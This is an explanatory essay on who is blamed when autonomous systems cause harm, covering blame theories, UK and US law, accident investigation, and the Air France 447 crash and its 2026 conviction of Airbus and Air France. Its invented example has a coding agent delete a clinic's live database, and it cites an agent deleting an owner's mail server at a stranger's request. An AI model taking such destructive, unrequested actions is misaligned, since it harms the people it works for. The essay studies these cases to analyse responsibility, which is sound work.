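# Who is blamed when an autonomous system causes harm: aircraft, cars and AI agents

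## Who can be blamed, in what sense, and by whom

An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a task with little human direction while it runs. Examples include aircraft autopilots, self-driving cars and AI agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. When an autonomous system causes harm, several people and organizations may have contributed, and the person nearest to the harm may have had little control over what the machine did. Lawyers, philosophers, psychologists and safety engineers all consider who should answer for the harm, but they do not always mean the same thing by "responsible".

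An invented incident helps to keep the meanings apart. A small firm sells appointment software to dental clinics. One clinic complains that its bookings show an hour late. An engineer at the firm asks a coding agent to fix the fault and goes into a meeting. The agent traces the fault to a table in the live database, tries to rebuild the table and deletes it. Four years of the clinic's appointments and treatment notes are gone. At least seven parties had a hand in this:

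- The engineer launched the agent with a setting that let it run commands without asking. The engineer is the operator, the person directly supervising or using the system when the harm occurs.
- The employer told its staff to use the agent and gave it a password to the live database. It put the system into use, which makes it the deployer.
- The tool vendor built the coding tool around another company's model and included no confirmation step for deletions.
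- The model developer trained the language model inside the tool.
- The cloud provider hosts the database, and its service carried out the deletion at once, with no waiting period.
- The model produced the command.
- The customer, the clinic, had switched off the nightly export that would have left it a copy.

The list could also include the person who made the request. In one case study in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which covers agents working on email and chat, an agent deleted its owner's entire mail server because someone other than the owner had asked it to. Other writers group the parties by layer. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, lists providers, integrators, deployers and overseers (internal reviewers and outside regulators). According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the EU's AI Act distinguishes model providers, system providers and deployers.

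These layers matter for blame because people working on one layer often know little about the others. Almost every product in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of agents already on the market, runs on a model from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, with other companies' software on top. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that a model developer cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only from a particular set of tools and permissions, though it is better placed than anyone downstream to stop the model from producing certain content. In the dental case, the model developer did not know about the database password, and the employer could not inspect the model's training.

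### Causing, deserving blame, being at fault, paying

In ordinary talk, people often don't distinguish between four things: causing a harm, deserving moral blame for it, being legally at fault, and having to pay. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) takes a similar list from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. That list combines legal fault and payment under liability, and also includes role-responsibility, meaning the tasks and duties that come with a job.

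Causing is the broadest of the four. Porter and colleagues suggest asking whether something was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the harm. In the dental case, one such set contains the agent's command, the engineer's setting, the password, the lack of a confirmation step, the instant deletion and the clinic's lack of a copy. If any one of these conditions had not held, the clinic would probably still have its data. All seven parties, including the clinic, are causes by this test, so establishing cause does little to narrow down who can be blamed. Porter and colleagues treat causing the harm as necessary for moral responsibility and for liability, but not sufficient for either.

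Moral blame also requires that the party had a practical choice, could have foreseen the result, and took less care than others could expect. If the setting was company policy and nobody had told the engineer that the password opened the live database, the engineer helped to cause the loss but hardly deserves blame for it. The engineer would deserve blame if a warning had appeared and they had dismissed it to get to the meeting. Early accounts of an incident tend to lack small facts like this one, which can reverse the judgement.

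*Agents of Chaos* distinguishes three questions about blame: how people in fact assign it (the psychologist's question), how they should assign it (the philosopher's), and how courts settle fault and with what consequences (the lawyer's). An experiment on blame can answer only the first. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who absorbs blame for a system over which they had little control. In such cases, people assign blame differently from how they should.

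The law has its own tests for fault. In England, the United States and other common-law countries, the usual test is negligence, which has four elements: the party owed the claimant a duty of care, it breached that duty, the breach caused the harm, and the harm fell within the scope of the duty. The party's conduct is compared with that of a reasonable person doing the same job, so a new engineer who tried their best can be negligent without anyone thinking less of them. Conversely, the clinic's staff may be furious with the model developer for advertising its model as safe, but a court may still find that the developer owed the clinic no duty. Criminal fault generally requires a guilty mind (intention, recklessness or knowledge) as well as a guilty act, although some regulatory offences don't require a guilty mind. On the facts so far, nobody in the dental case appears to have committed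 a crime.

A party that did nothing wrong can still have to pay. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for its employee's negligence, even if it trained and supervised the employee perfectly. Under strict product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defective product without proof of carelessness. A contract can also make a party liable, but generally only to the others who signed it. The cloud provider's contract is with the software firm, so the clinic will struggle to sue on it. A party that is clearly at fault may pay nothing because nobody sues it.

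The model bears only the first of the four kinds of responsibility, the causal kind. Porter and colleagues write that AI systems are not legal persons in any legal system, and that they are not moral agents either, because they cannot choose to act differently. "The AI deleted our data" may be a true statement about cause, but it does not establish any of the other three. Porter and colleagues warn that talk of transferring responsibility to a machine can help people and firms avoid their own.

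*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) takes the contrary view, at least for some cases. It argues that holding an agent itself accountable could be useful when its owner has died and the agent is still running, or when the owner is hiding behind anonymous shell companies. The argument concerns responsibility gaps, cases in which no human seems to meet the usual conditions for being responsible. It has some force where nobody can find an owner, but it does not apply to the dental case, where both the employer and the vendor can be found.

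### Supervised and unsupervised automation

How much responsibility an operator bears depends on what the operator's job was at the time. Driver assistance steers and brakes, but the person in the seat remains the driver throughout and must keep watching the road, so missing a hazard is that person's failure. Automated driving can look identical from the pavement, but it does not require a human to watch the road, so looking away is not a failure.

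British criminal law now makes this distinction. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the person in the driver's seat of a self-driving car, the "user-in-charge", commits no offence through the way the car drives itself. According to a UK Parliament paper on the bill, a vehicle counts as self-driving only if it can drive safely and follow all traffic rules without a human needing to monitor or control it. The user-in-charge still has some duties. *Welcoming the Automated Vehicles Act* (2024), a briefing from the British transport-safety body PACTS, lists roadworthiness, maintenance and taking back control when the car gives notice.

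The protection ends once the car has issued a handover demand and the time allowed for the handover has run out. It does not cover someone who parks badly and walks away, or who tampers with the equipment to switch the system on where it is not authorised. In court, the person must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time. These sections did not take effect when the Act became law in 2024. They deal only with offences, not with who compensates the victim.

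The handover is the weak point of any such scheme. Porter and colleagues argue that a role has to be one a person can perform, and they give instant human takeover of an automated vehicle as an example of a role that people can't perform. Coding agents blur the roles further. The engineer's job is to read the commands if the agent asks before running each one, but otherwise the engineer can only inspect the result. In the dental case a single setting separates these two jobs, and unless the employer said which one it expected, people will argue afterwards about what the engineer was supposed to do.

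### Who assigns blame, and how soon

Reporters are the first to assign blame, often within hours. They can damage a reputation but cannot fine anyone. In the first days they have little information. After a transport accident in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) tries to brief them at the scene once a day, usually for two to five days. According to the NTSB's *Media Resources*, its briefers do not analyse the facts or speculate about what they mean, and companies taking part in the investigation risk exclusion if they release information without permission. The NTSB does not investigate cases where an AI agent deletes a database, so the first account will probably come from the engineer, the employer or the vendor, each of whom has something to lose by it.

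An employer can suspend the engineer the same day, before anybody has read the agent's logs. It wants to restore the service and keep the customer, and it is a party to the case it is judging. Regulators look mainly at firms. They can demand changes, impose penalties or withdraw a permission. An urgent order to stop may take days, and a penalty may take years.

Accident investigators have a different purpose from all of these. They look for causes to prevent similar accidents, and they do not set liability. Under the NTSB's rules (2022), an investigation is a fact-finding proceeding with no adverse parties, and does not aim to determine anyone's "rights, liabilities, or blame". It ends in a finding of probable cause and, often, in safety recommendations. Manufacturers and airlines supply technical staff to help, but they may not send anyone who holds a legal position or represents claimants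 or insurers. ICAO, the UN agency for civil aviation, likewise describes prevention as the "sole purpose" of an investigation under its international rules, and Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* excludes blame and liability from the purpose of the country's inspectors of self-driving vehicles.

The U.S. Code also bars the use of any part of an NTSB report as evidence in a civil action for damages over the accident. Federal regulations in the eCFR apply this bar to the report containing the Board's determinations, including probable cause. In *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech*, which Mondaq described in *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It*, one side argued that factual information from an investigation was still admissible. The judge struck out the report and the parts of an expert's declaration that relied on it.

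The public can still read a probable cause as a verdict. Porter and colleagues report that NHS England advises investigators of patient-safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because of its association with blame. They think this worry is easy to overstate, since causing a harm is only a precondition for being to blame for it. The distinction is logically correct, but a newspaper reader who sees "pilot error" is unlikely to draw it.

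Accident investigations are slow by design. A preliminary factual report should appear within 30 days and the final report within 12 months, according to *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a guide from IFALPA, the international pilots' federation. The NTSB gives itself 12 to 24 months in *The Investigative Process*. Many states take longer. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, found that only 63% of the reports from investigations between 2019 and 2023 met the states' treaty obligations, with regional figures from 81% in the Commonwealth of Independent States to 19% in Africa. Some investigations stop before they produce any report. New ICAO standards, adopted in March 2026 and applicable from November 2028, are meant to prevent both this and conflicts of interest.

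Prosecutors decide whether to charge somebody with a crime, and they act to protect the public and to punish. In US federal courts, the median felony case took 7.4 months from filing to disposition in the year to June 2026, according to the U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile*. That figure excludes the time prosecutors spent deciding whether to charge. Nearly half of the defendants faced immigration charges, and a contested case about an autopilot would very likely take longer.

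Civil juries, which decide whether one party owes another compensation, assign blame last. In the year to September 2025, the median federal civil case that reached trial took 33.7 months from filing to get there. Of the 355,243 civil cases in the U.S. Courts' *Table C-5* that ended that year, only 1,462 (about 0.4%) ended at trial. Excluding one northern Florida district, where nearly 150,000 cases closed with almost no trials, the share is 0.7%. Jury verdicts on fault therefore cover a small and probably unusual sample of the disputes that people bring.

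In many places, a civil jury can divide legal fault among the parties in percentages that add up to 100, for instance 50% to the dental software firm, 30% to the tool vendor and 20% to the clinic for keeping no copy. A party's payment may differ from its share, because some rules let the victim collect the whole sum from one party, and many reduce the victim's award by the victim's own percentage.

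## What theories predict about where blame will land

Philosophers, psychologists and engineers have proposed several accounts of who gets blamed after a machine causes harm. Some of these began as arguments about who deserves blame, so testing them requires a prediction about whom people will actually blame. Two versions of the dental case can serve as examples. In the original, nobody supervises the agent. In the supervised version, the agent asks the engineer before running each command, and the engineer approves the one that deletes the clinic's records.

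### The nearest human

A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that in an automated system, the human can instead protect the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame. The machine takes over more control, while rules and habits leave responsibility with the human. In the United States, a federal regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft. It has not changed for decades, although the autopilot now controls most of a typical flight. Certification standards also shift blame to the pilot, because they count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. When a bad handover causes an accident, the software has met its standard, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can have failed.

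One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that the system held too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that set off the accident, but had chosen not to shut the reactor down. Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident "primarily on human error" in a front-page headline. A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant, but still concluded that without human failures the accident would have been minor.

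Crumple zones do not always form. In the mid-1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, led to massive overdoses, and a *New York Times* headline attributed a death to "Computer Mistake". The technicians could not have seen the fault, because the machine indicated that it had delivered no dose. The accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already pointed to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects crumple zones mainly where an accident makes the news at once and the operator had some visible chance to step in.

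The theory predicts that the first accounts of the supervised version of the dental case will put most of the blame on the engineer. If early accounts of such cases regularly blamed the employer or the vendor instead, that would count against the theory. Elish picked Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France 447 to illustrate the pattern, so they can't show how common it is. Showing that people *mis*place the blame also requires a separate estimate of how much control the operator had. The operators at Three Mile Island did switch off the pumps, as Elish accepts.

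### Why supervisors fail when they are needed

Research on human factors, the study of how people work with machines, explains why the operator blamed for an accident has so often made a real mistake. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The rest is mostly watching for rare failures and taking over when one occurs. Bainbridge wrote that people can keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens for only about half an hour. Taking over requires skills that operators need most when the situation is abnormal, but these skills fade without practice, and operators get less practice as the machine becomes more reliable.

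Automation complacency is the decline in people's attention when they supervise a machine that usually works. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh demonstrated it in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Their volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines. Volunteers whose system stayed equally reliable throughout missed far more of its failures than those whose system alternated between high and low reliability. When people had only the engines to watch, they caught nearly all the failures. Complacency is therefore partly a sensible way for busy people to divide their attention, giving less to whatever has not gone wrong lately, and telling them to be more careful doesn't remove their other tasks.

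This research is about performance, so it takes a further step to get a prediction about blame. After an accident with a supervised machine, the record will often show that the supervisor had a warning and some time to react but did not. Most readers will see carelessness, while a human factors specialist is more likely to see a job that few people could have done. The theory therefore predicts that specialist investigators will blame the design more, and the supervisor less, than reporters, managers and other lay people do. It is less useful for agents that nobody was meant to watch, although somebody may still have had the job of checking the result.

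### Nobody, or too many people

The idea of a responsibility gap starts from two of the usual conditions for blame, knowledge and control. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that the operating manual determines who meets these conditions for an ordinary machine. Anyone who runs the machine as the manual describes takes on both control of it and responsibility for it. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible. This division no longer works when a machine keeps learning while in use. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, at considerable cost. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since delivery. On Matthias's account, nobody had enough control over the lift to be responsible for the delay.

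*Killer Robots* (Sparrow 2007) applies the argument to an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers could not predict the decision, and may have warned the buyer that the weapon could pick wrong targets. The commanding officer sent the weapon out but did not choose the target. The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it makes no sense. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, whose commanders do not fully control them but who are too immature to bear responsibility themselves. He says armed forces prefer to hold the officer responsible, and objects that this may punish someone for a decision they did not control. People can therefore be blamed even when nobody deserves it.

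*Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (Danaher, 2016) argues that people who suffer harm look for a culprit and want a punishment that matches the wrong. Robots will cause more harm as they do more tasks, but they lack the mental capacities that blame requires, and their makers will often have neither intended the harm nor been reckless about it. Compensation is the easier problem, since strict and vicarious liability can identify someone to pay, but the wish to punish remains. Danaher expects it to produce scapegoats and weaken trust in the law. This prediction would be wrong if victims of an unsupervised agent accepted the harm as they might accept storm damage. A later paper, *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022), argues that gaps in responsibility are sometimes welcome.

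Several philosophers deny that the gap exists, or think it smaller than it looks. Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) argues against the assumption that technology creates one. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) explains that part of Tigard's reply is that responsibility includes the duty to give reasons as well as exposure to punishment, so a party that cannot fairly be punished may still have to explain itself. The firm that set up the lift can give such an explanation. Da Silva also sets out conditions, proposed by Köhler and co-authors, under which a gap can be partial. A gap exists if nobody can fittingly be held to account, or if some people can but their individual shares of responsibility add up to less than the harm seems to call for.

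Whether the capsizing of the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry on which nearly 200 people died in 1987, counts as a responsibility gap depends on this definition. *Responsibility Gaps* treats it as a possible gap, an example taken from the philosopher Philip Pettit, because the courts found no individual seriously enough at fault. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) uses the same disaster as an example of a case where several people were responsible and the difficulty lay in working out each one's share. A crew member was asleep and had left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship's design was also flawed.

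In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility. He compares this to the case of a lorry driver who, through sheer bad luck, runs over a child. The driver did nothing wrong, but drivers have an obligation to guard against such accidents, and the child's parents can rightly demand an explanation. If the lorry drives itself, engineers, testers, compliance officers, interface designers and users may all have contributed to the crash.

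The gap theory implies that the total blame placed on people should fall as a machine acts more on its own. If responsibility is instead abundant, the total should not fall but should be spread over more parties, with long arguments over each party's share. Asking survey respondents only "who is most to blame?" could not distinguish the two theories, because it would not measure the total.

The gap argument also has a weakness when applied to AI agents. The tool vendor in the dental case could not have predicted the particular command, but it could easily have predicted that an agent with access to a live database would eventually delete something. Matthias acknowledges in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without advertising its dangers. That exception covers many cases when makers know their product makes mistakes.

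### The machine

Some people blame the machine, whether or not a machine can deserve blame. Danaher cites evidence that humans readily see agency behind things that move by themselves, and a 2006 experiment by Kim and Hinds in which people held a delivery robot more responsible when it had more autonomy. If the public blames a machine instead of the people involved, the manufacturer has a reason to make the machine seem to have a mind of its own. Danaher finds this especially worrying where the manufacturer deserves the blame.

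Calling a system autonomous may be enough to shift blame away from people. *The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) points out that engineers call a system autonomous if it runs without a prompt at each step, while Kantian moral philosophers use the word for a rational being's capacity to give itself moral law. No current AI system has that capacity. But "the agent acted autonomously" can sound like a full explanation, and it draws attention away from the people who set the permissions and approved the deployment. In the dental case, that explanation would leave out the employer's decision to hand over the password.

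The scapegoat theory depends on blame being roughly a fixed sum, so that blaming the machine more means blaming people less. That may not be true, since a clinic manager can be furious with the agent and no less furious with the software firm. Researchers could test the theory by describing the same deletion to two groups, to one as the work of a script and to the other as the decision of an agent, and letting readers blame as many parties as they like. The results would support the theory only if the second group blamed the machine more and the people less. Even then, the effect might not last, because Danaher doubts that blaming a robot would satisfy people, and Sparrow thinks a machine cannot be punished unless it can suffer.

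### The firm

The firm that deploys an agent chooses the product, sets its permissions and decides how many people supervise it. The firm also has more money than its engineers. If blame follows control and resources, it should fall on the firm.

Military commanders answer for what their troops do, which offers a model for autonomous systems. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues against Sparrow that the chain of command can settle who is responsible for an autonomous weapon. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility for a machine in advance. Danaher considers a similar rule for companies, in which senior managers would answer for the robots they release. If everyone knew the rule beforehand, managers would have a reason to build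 in safeguards such as kill switches, and blaming them would be fairer. But the rule could still punish managers for things they did not know about, and it works badly for software built by a loose network of programmers with no hierarchy.

Control and resources also need to be considered separately. Resources predict who pays, because victims sue parties that can afford to compensate them, but they are a poorer guide to whom people resent. After the 2008 financial crisis, Danaher notes, many people were not satisfied with fines for banks and wanted individual bankers and chief executives punished. Money can also help a firm avoid blame. Elish describes the early coverage of Three Mile Island as focused on operator error, and press releases from the plant's management were among the sources for that coverage. A fair test would vary a firm's wealth and its control over the agent separately.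 If the theory is right about control, a firm that locked the agent's settings should attract more blame than an equally rich firm that left them to its engineers.

### How people work out blame, step by step

The theories so far each favour a particular target. The Path Model of Blame, which Bertram Malle, Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe proposed in *A Theory of Blame* (2014), describes instead how an ordinary person reaches a judgement about any target. It begins when someone notices that a bad event has broken a norm. They then consider, in this order:

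1. **Causation.** Did this party cause the event? If not, they do not blame it.
2. **Intention.** Did the party bring the event about on purpose? If so, the amount of blame depends on the party's reasons, and a good reason reduces it.
3. **Obligation to prevent.** If the event was unintentional, should the party have prevented it?
4. **Capacity to prevent.** Could the party have prevented it? An unintentional harm attracts blame only if the party had both the obligation and the capacity.

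Kiener's test for answerability depends on a person's obligations, not on whether they could have prevented the harm. A lorry driver who could not have avoided hitting a child still owes the parents an explanation, but the Path Model predicts that he will attract little or no blame.

Suppose that in the supervised version of the dental case the agent has asked for approval sixty times since lunch, each time for something harmless. The sixty-first request would delete the table, and the engineer approves it. The approval helped cause the loss, but the engineer did not mean to destroy anyone's records, so the next question is whether the engineer had an obligation to prevent this. The engineer did, because reading the commands was part of the job. People are likely to disagree about capacity, meaning whether the engineer could have prevented the loss. The command was on the screen and the engineer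 knew how to read it, but after sixty harmless requests very few people would still have been reading closely.

In the Path Model's terms, a moral crumple zone forms when people overestimate the operator's capacity to prevent the harm. To test this, researchers could tell one group only that the engineer approved the deletion, and tell another group that the request also followed sixty others that looked the same. If the Path Model is right, the second group should blame the engineer less. If both groups blame the engineer equally, either people do not treat limited attention as a limit on capacity, or they want someone to blame and the engineer is closest.

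Every step of the Path Model gives a reason to blame the employer, which supplied the password, had a duty to protect the clinic's data, and could have given the agent a password that did not allow deletions. The vendor can argue that its tool asked for approval, though the tool presented the deletion in the same way as a harmless command. But people can only judge parties they know about, and someone who reads "engineer approves deletion of patient records" may never learn about the password and so never consider the employer. The Path Model can therefore predict the same target of blame as the crumple zone theory in the first news report, but a different one in the verdict a year later.

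It is harder to predict whether people will blame the agent. Someone who thinks it deleted the table on purpose will consider its reasons, and repairing the bookings was a fairly good one. Someone who thinks the loss was an accident has to decide whether software can have an obligation, and may well blame the agent if they believe it can.

In the unsupervised version, the engineer was in a meeting and could not have stopped the command, so blame depends on what people did beforehand, namely who turned off the approval requests and who gave the agent access to the live database. How blame divides between the engineer and the employer then depends largely on whether turning off the requests was company policy.

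| Theory | Supervised agent | Unsupervised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Moral crumple zone | The operator takes most of the blame, above all in early accounts. | The pull towards the operator weakens, but may still catch whoever launched the agent. |
| Human factors | The operator misses the warning. Lay people blame the operator, and specialists blame the design. | There is no lapse of supervision to find, so blame moves to the design and to any missing checks. |
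| Responsibility gap | The operator takes blame, some of it undeserved. | People's combined blame falls, and the wish to punish someone goes unsatisfied. |
| Abundance of responsibility | Blame spreads over the operator, deployer and developer. | Blame spreads mainly over the deployer and developer, who dispute their shares. |
| Machine as scapegoat | The machine takes some blame, and the operator takes less as a result. | The machine takes more, and every human party takes less. |
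| Resources and control | The firm takes more blame than the operator, and pays. | The firm takes nearly all the blame, and pays. |
| Path Model of Blame | Blame on the operator depends on whether they could have spotted and stopped the harm. | Blame goes to whoever set the permissions and could have limited them. |

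## Air accidents: how investigators and courts divided responsibility

Lawrence Sperry's autopilot first flew successfully in New York in 1913. Ever since, investigators and courts have had to decide who is responsible for a flight controlled by both a pilot and a machine. Their decisions have sometimes changed within a single case. After Air France 447 crashed in 2009, French judges dropped the case against the airline and the manufacturer, then acquitted both at trial, and in 2026 convicted both on appeal.

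### The autopilot in court

Newspapers welcomed early autopilots as a cure for human error. In *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!*, Elish and Hwang (2015) quote a 1916 headline announcing that a new device "makes airships foolproof". They also quote a magazine report on an American military aircraft that crossed the Atlantic under automatic control in 1947, while most of the crew played cards and read books.

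In *Brouse v. United States* (1949), a federal court in Ohio ruled on a collision between an Army plane on autopilot and a small civilian plane. The court held that whoever is in charge of an aircraft under automatic control must still keep a proper lookout. It found the Army pilot at fault, but the government, as the pilot's employer, had to pay.

Elish and Hwang argued that this became the general pattern in the United States. As machines took over more of the flying, legislators and judges kept focusing on the pilot and fitted the autopilot into existing negligence and product liability law without much trouble. Elish and Hwang therefore doubted that driverless cars would cause the legal crisis other writers predicted. They considered the pattern unfair and wanted the people who design the software and its controls to also be held accountable.

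A practical reason for holding pilots responsible was that they appeared able to prevent an accident by switching off the autopilot. Law firm BLG's overview, *Autonomous Technology and Aviation Litigation* (2018), says engineers designed the older systems so that a pilot could always shut down a failed autopilot by hand. However, Elish argues in Slate's *Letting Autopilot Off the Hook* (2016) that automation changes the kind of control a pilot has, because the machine hands over the aircraft in conditions that pilots now rarely fly in themselves.

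Published cases may overstate how often pilots were held responsible, because a manufacturer that expects to lose has good reason to settle privately.

### The last minutes of Air France 447

Air France 447, an Airbus A330, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 216 passengers and 12 crew. The times and readings below come from the *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency.

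Shortly after 2 a.m. UTC, the captain went to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit. The copilot at the controls was 32 and had flown this type of aircraft for 807 hours. The plane was cruising at 35,000 feet, near the top of a cloud layer.

At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust. Ice crystals had very probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the computers were receiving inconsistent speeds. The flight controls also switched to alternate law, a mode without the usual protection against a stall. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up, and pilots recover by lowering the nose.

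The false readings lasted about a minute at most. The procedure for this failure was based on setting the aircraft's pitch and engine thrust, but neither copilot called for it. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. His colleague said they had lost the speed readings, saw that they were climbing and asked him several times to descend. He lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing to about 38,000 feet and slowed down.

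The stall warning began to sound continuously at 2:10:51. The pilot applied full thrust and raised the nose again. Neither copilot mentioned the warning. It sounded for 54 seconds and stopped at about the time the captain came back, although the stall was getting worse. The computers are designed to reject readings of the wing's angle when the measured speed is below 60 knots, and they give no stall warning without a valid angle. When the pilot did push the nose down, which was the correct action, the readings became valid and the warning started again.

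The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people on board died.

### The 2012 findings and the headlines

The BEA published its conclusions in two parts, which give very different impressions of who was at fault. The first part lists a sequence of six events, beginning with the inconsistent speed readings. The other five are crew errors or omissions, from the inappropriate control inputs to the failure to recognise the stall.

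The second part explains why the crew might have acted as they did. The copilots had never practised manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude. No cockpit message clearly indicated that the computers had detected inconsistent airspeeds. The crew may have thought the aircraft was shaking because it was flying too fast. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that guide the pilot's inputs, disappeared and reappeared several times. Whenever the bars were visible, they prompted the pilot to raise the nose, according to AIN's *Court Acquits Airbus, Air France in AF447 Manslaughter Trial* (2023).

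The BEA also found that crews in earlier incidents had repeatedly failed to apply the airspeed procedure, and that nobody had noticed the pattern and dealt with it. Airbus and Air France had already decided to replace the probes with a newer model, and the first aircraft received them on 30 May 2009, the day before flight 447 took off. Europe's regulator had reviewed the icing incidents and decided not to make the replacement compulsory.

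More broadly, the investigators criticized the safety model, in which designers and regulators had assumed that a surprised crew would first steady the aircraft and then quickly identify the fault. On this flight the crew did neither, and each failure made the other worse. This criticism is close to what human factors research would predict from specialists, although the BEA, like the NTSB, does not set out to apportion blame.

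Press attention shifted to the pilots' actions when the wreckage was discovered in 2011, according to *French Court Clears Air France, Airbus Over Rio-Paris Plane Crash* (2023), a Reuters report in Insurance Journal. For nearly two years after the crash, nobody had the flight recorders, and the only clues to the cause were coded fault messages that the aircraft had sent automatically to the ground. This is awkward for the moral crumple zone theory, at least in its simple form, because the focus on the pilots grew as the evidence improved.

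Elish's account of how the press covered the final report in July 2012 is better supported. American outlets led with the pilots' errors, and a CNN story left the known problem with the probes to its second half. Coverage elsewhere was more mixed. DW's headline, *Pilot error, sensors blamed* (2012), divided the blame, while Popham (2012), in *Final verdict on Air France 447*, told British readers that the crew had been helpless and stressed the failure of the flight director. Three stories are far too few to measure the coverage, but they show that journalists could read the same report and blame different causes.

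### From a dropped case to two convictions

The criminal case took almost 17 years. Investigating judges dismissed it on 29 August 2019, according to the chronology from the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026). Families and pilots' unions appealed, and on 12 May 2021 a chamber of that court sent both companies to trial for involuntary manslaughter. At the end of a nine-week trial in late 2022, the prosecutors argued that they could not establish guilt.

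The trial court acquitted Air France and Airbus on 17 April 2023, although it found that both had been negligent. Insurance Journal reports that Judge Sylvie Daunis listed four negligent acts by Airbus and one by Air France. Airbus, for example, had not ordered the replacement of the type of probe involved in earlier incidents, and had not combined reports from several airlines to identify the wider risk. Air France had not reminded its pilots of those incidents. But a probable causal link between the negligence and the crash was not enough for a criminal offence. The companies remained responsible in civil law and could owe compensation.

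The two copilots would probably have reacted better if Air France had trained them properly and Airbus had given them a clear message about the speeds. But nobody could be certain of this, and the judges were unwilling to convict on a probability.

The prosecution appealed ten days later, despite having asked for the acquittal. At the second trial, from 29 September to 27 November 2025, prosecutors asked for convictions. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies and held them "solely and entirely responsible" for the crash, as reported in Dawn's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 crash* (2026). The court's own summary, the Cour d'appel de Paris's *Les fautes retenues* (2026), lists six faults, the first four by Airbus and the last two by Air France:

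- Airbus did not program the cockpit display to show a general message about the origin of the fault in the first seconds, even after incidents in which all three probes had failed.
- It did not introduce its stall recovery procedure before the accident. According to the experts, the crew could still have saved the aircraft at 35,000 feet.
- It kept the failure in the "major" category when it should have been "hazardous", which would have allowed the regulator to order changes to training and procedures and to ground the aircraft.
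- It had the means to warn airlines about the icing incidents, but delayed and kept silent.
- Air France did not give its crews suitable training for the situation they met.
- It did not make proper use of what its own crews had reported about icing in 2008 and 2009.

The court found that each fault had contributed to the deaths indirectly but with certainty. The trial court had seen much the same negligence but had not found that it was certain to have contributed. Airbus had argued that the pilots' mistakes were the only cause and so broke the causal link between the company and the crash. The appeal judges rejected this argument based on the case file. According to Dawn, the presiding judge, Sylvie Madec, said the trial court had overlooked the causal chain within which the pilots acted. She added that the pilots had gone as far as their abilities allowed and that nothing could be held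 against them.

The court held the companies "solely" responsible, although the BEA counted five failures by the crew. The two accounts are compatible if causing a harm is distinct from deserving blame for it. The pilots' inputs stalled the aircraft, but the court thought the companies had left them unable to do better. Air France's defence partly supports the court's view. Its lawyer, Pascal Weil, said during the appeal trial that the airline had the means to provide high-altitude training and had sincerely believed it unnecessary, according to France 24's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026). However, most other crews who lost their airspeed readings in the same way landed safely. Poor preparation made a crash more likely, but it is reasonable to ask whether this crew's handling also deserves some of the blame.

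The court fined Air France and Airbus €225,000 each, the maximum, which The Nightly's *Court hears verdict in Air France and Airbus appeal case* puts at a few minutes of either company's revenue. Some Brazilian families were disappointed that no executive faced charges, according to the magazine Airways. Such charges are difficult under French law because, while a company can be guilty through ordinary negligence, an individual who contributed only indirectly to a death must have deliberately broken a safety rule or committed a serious fault that exposed others to a risk the individual could not have been unaware of.

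Both companies said they would take the case to the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court. Airbus points out in *AF447 Flight* (2026) that the ruling contradicts the dismissal of 2019 and the acquittal of 2023. The Court of Cassation does not reconsider the facts, but it can uphold the conviction, annul it or order another trial. It had announced no decision by early December 2026.

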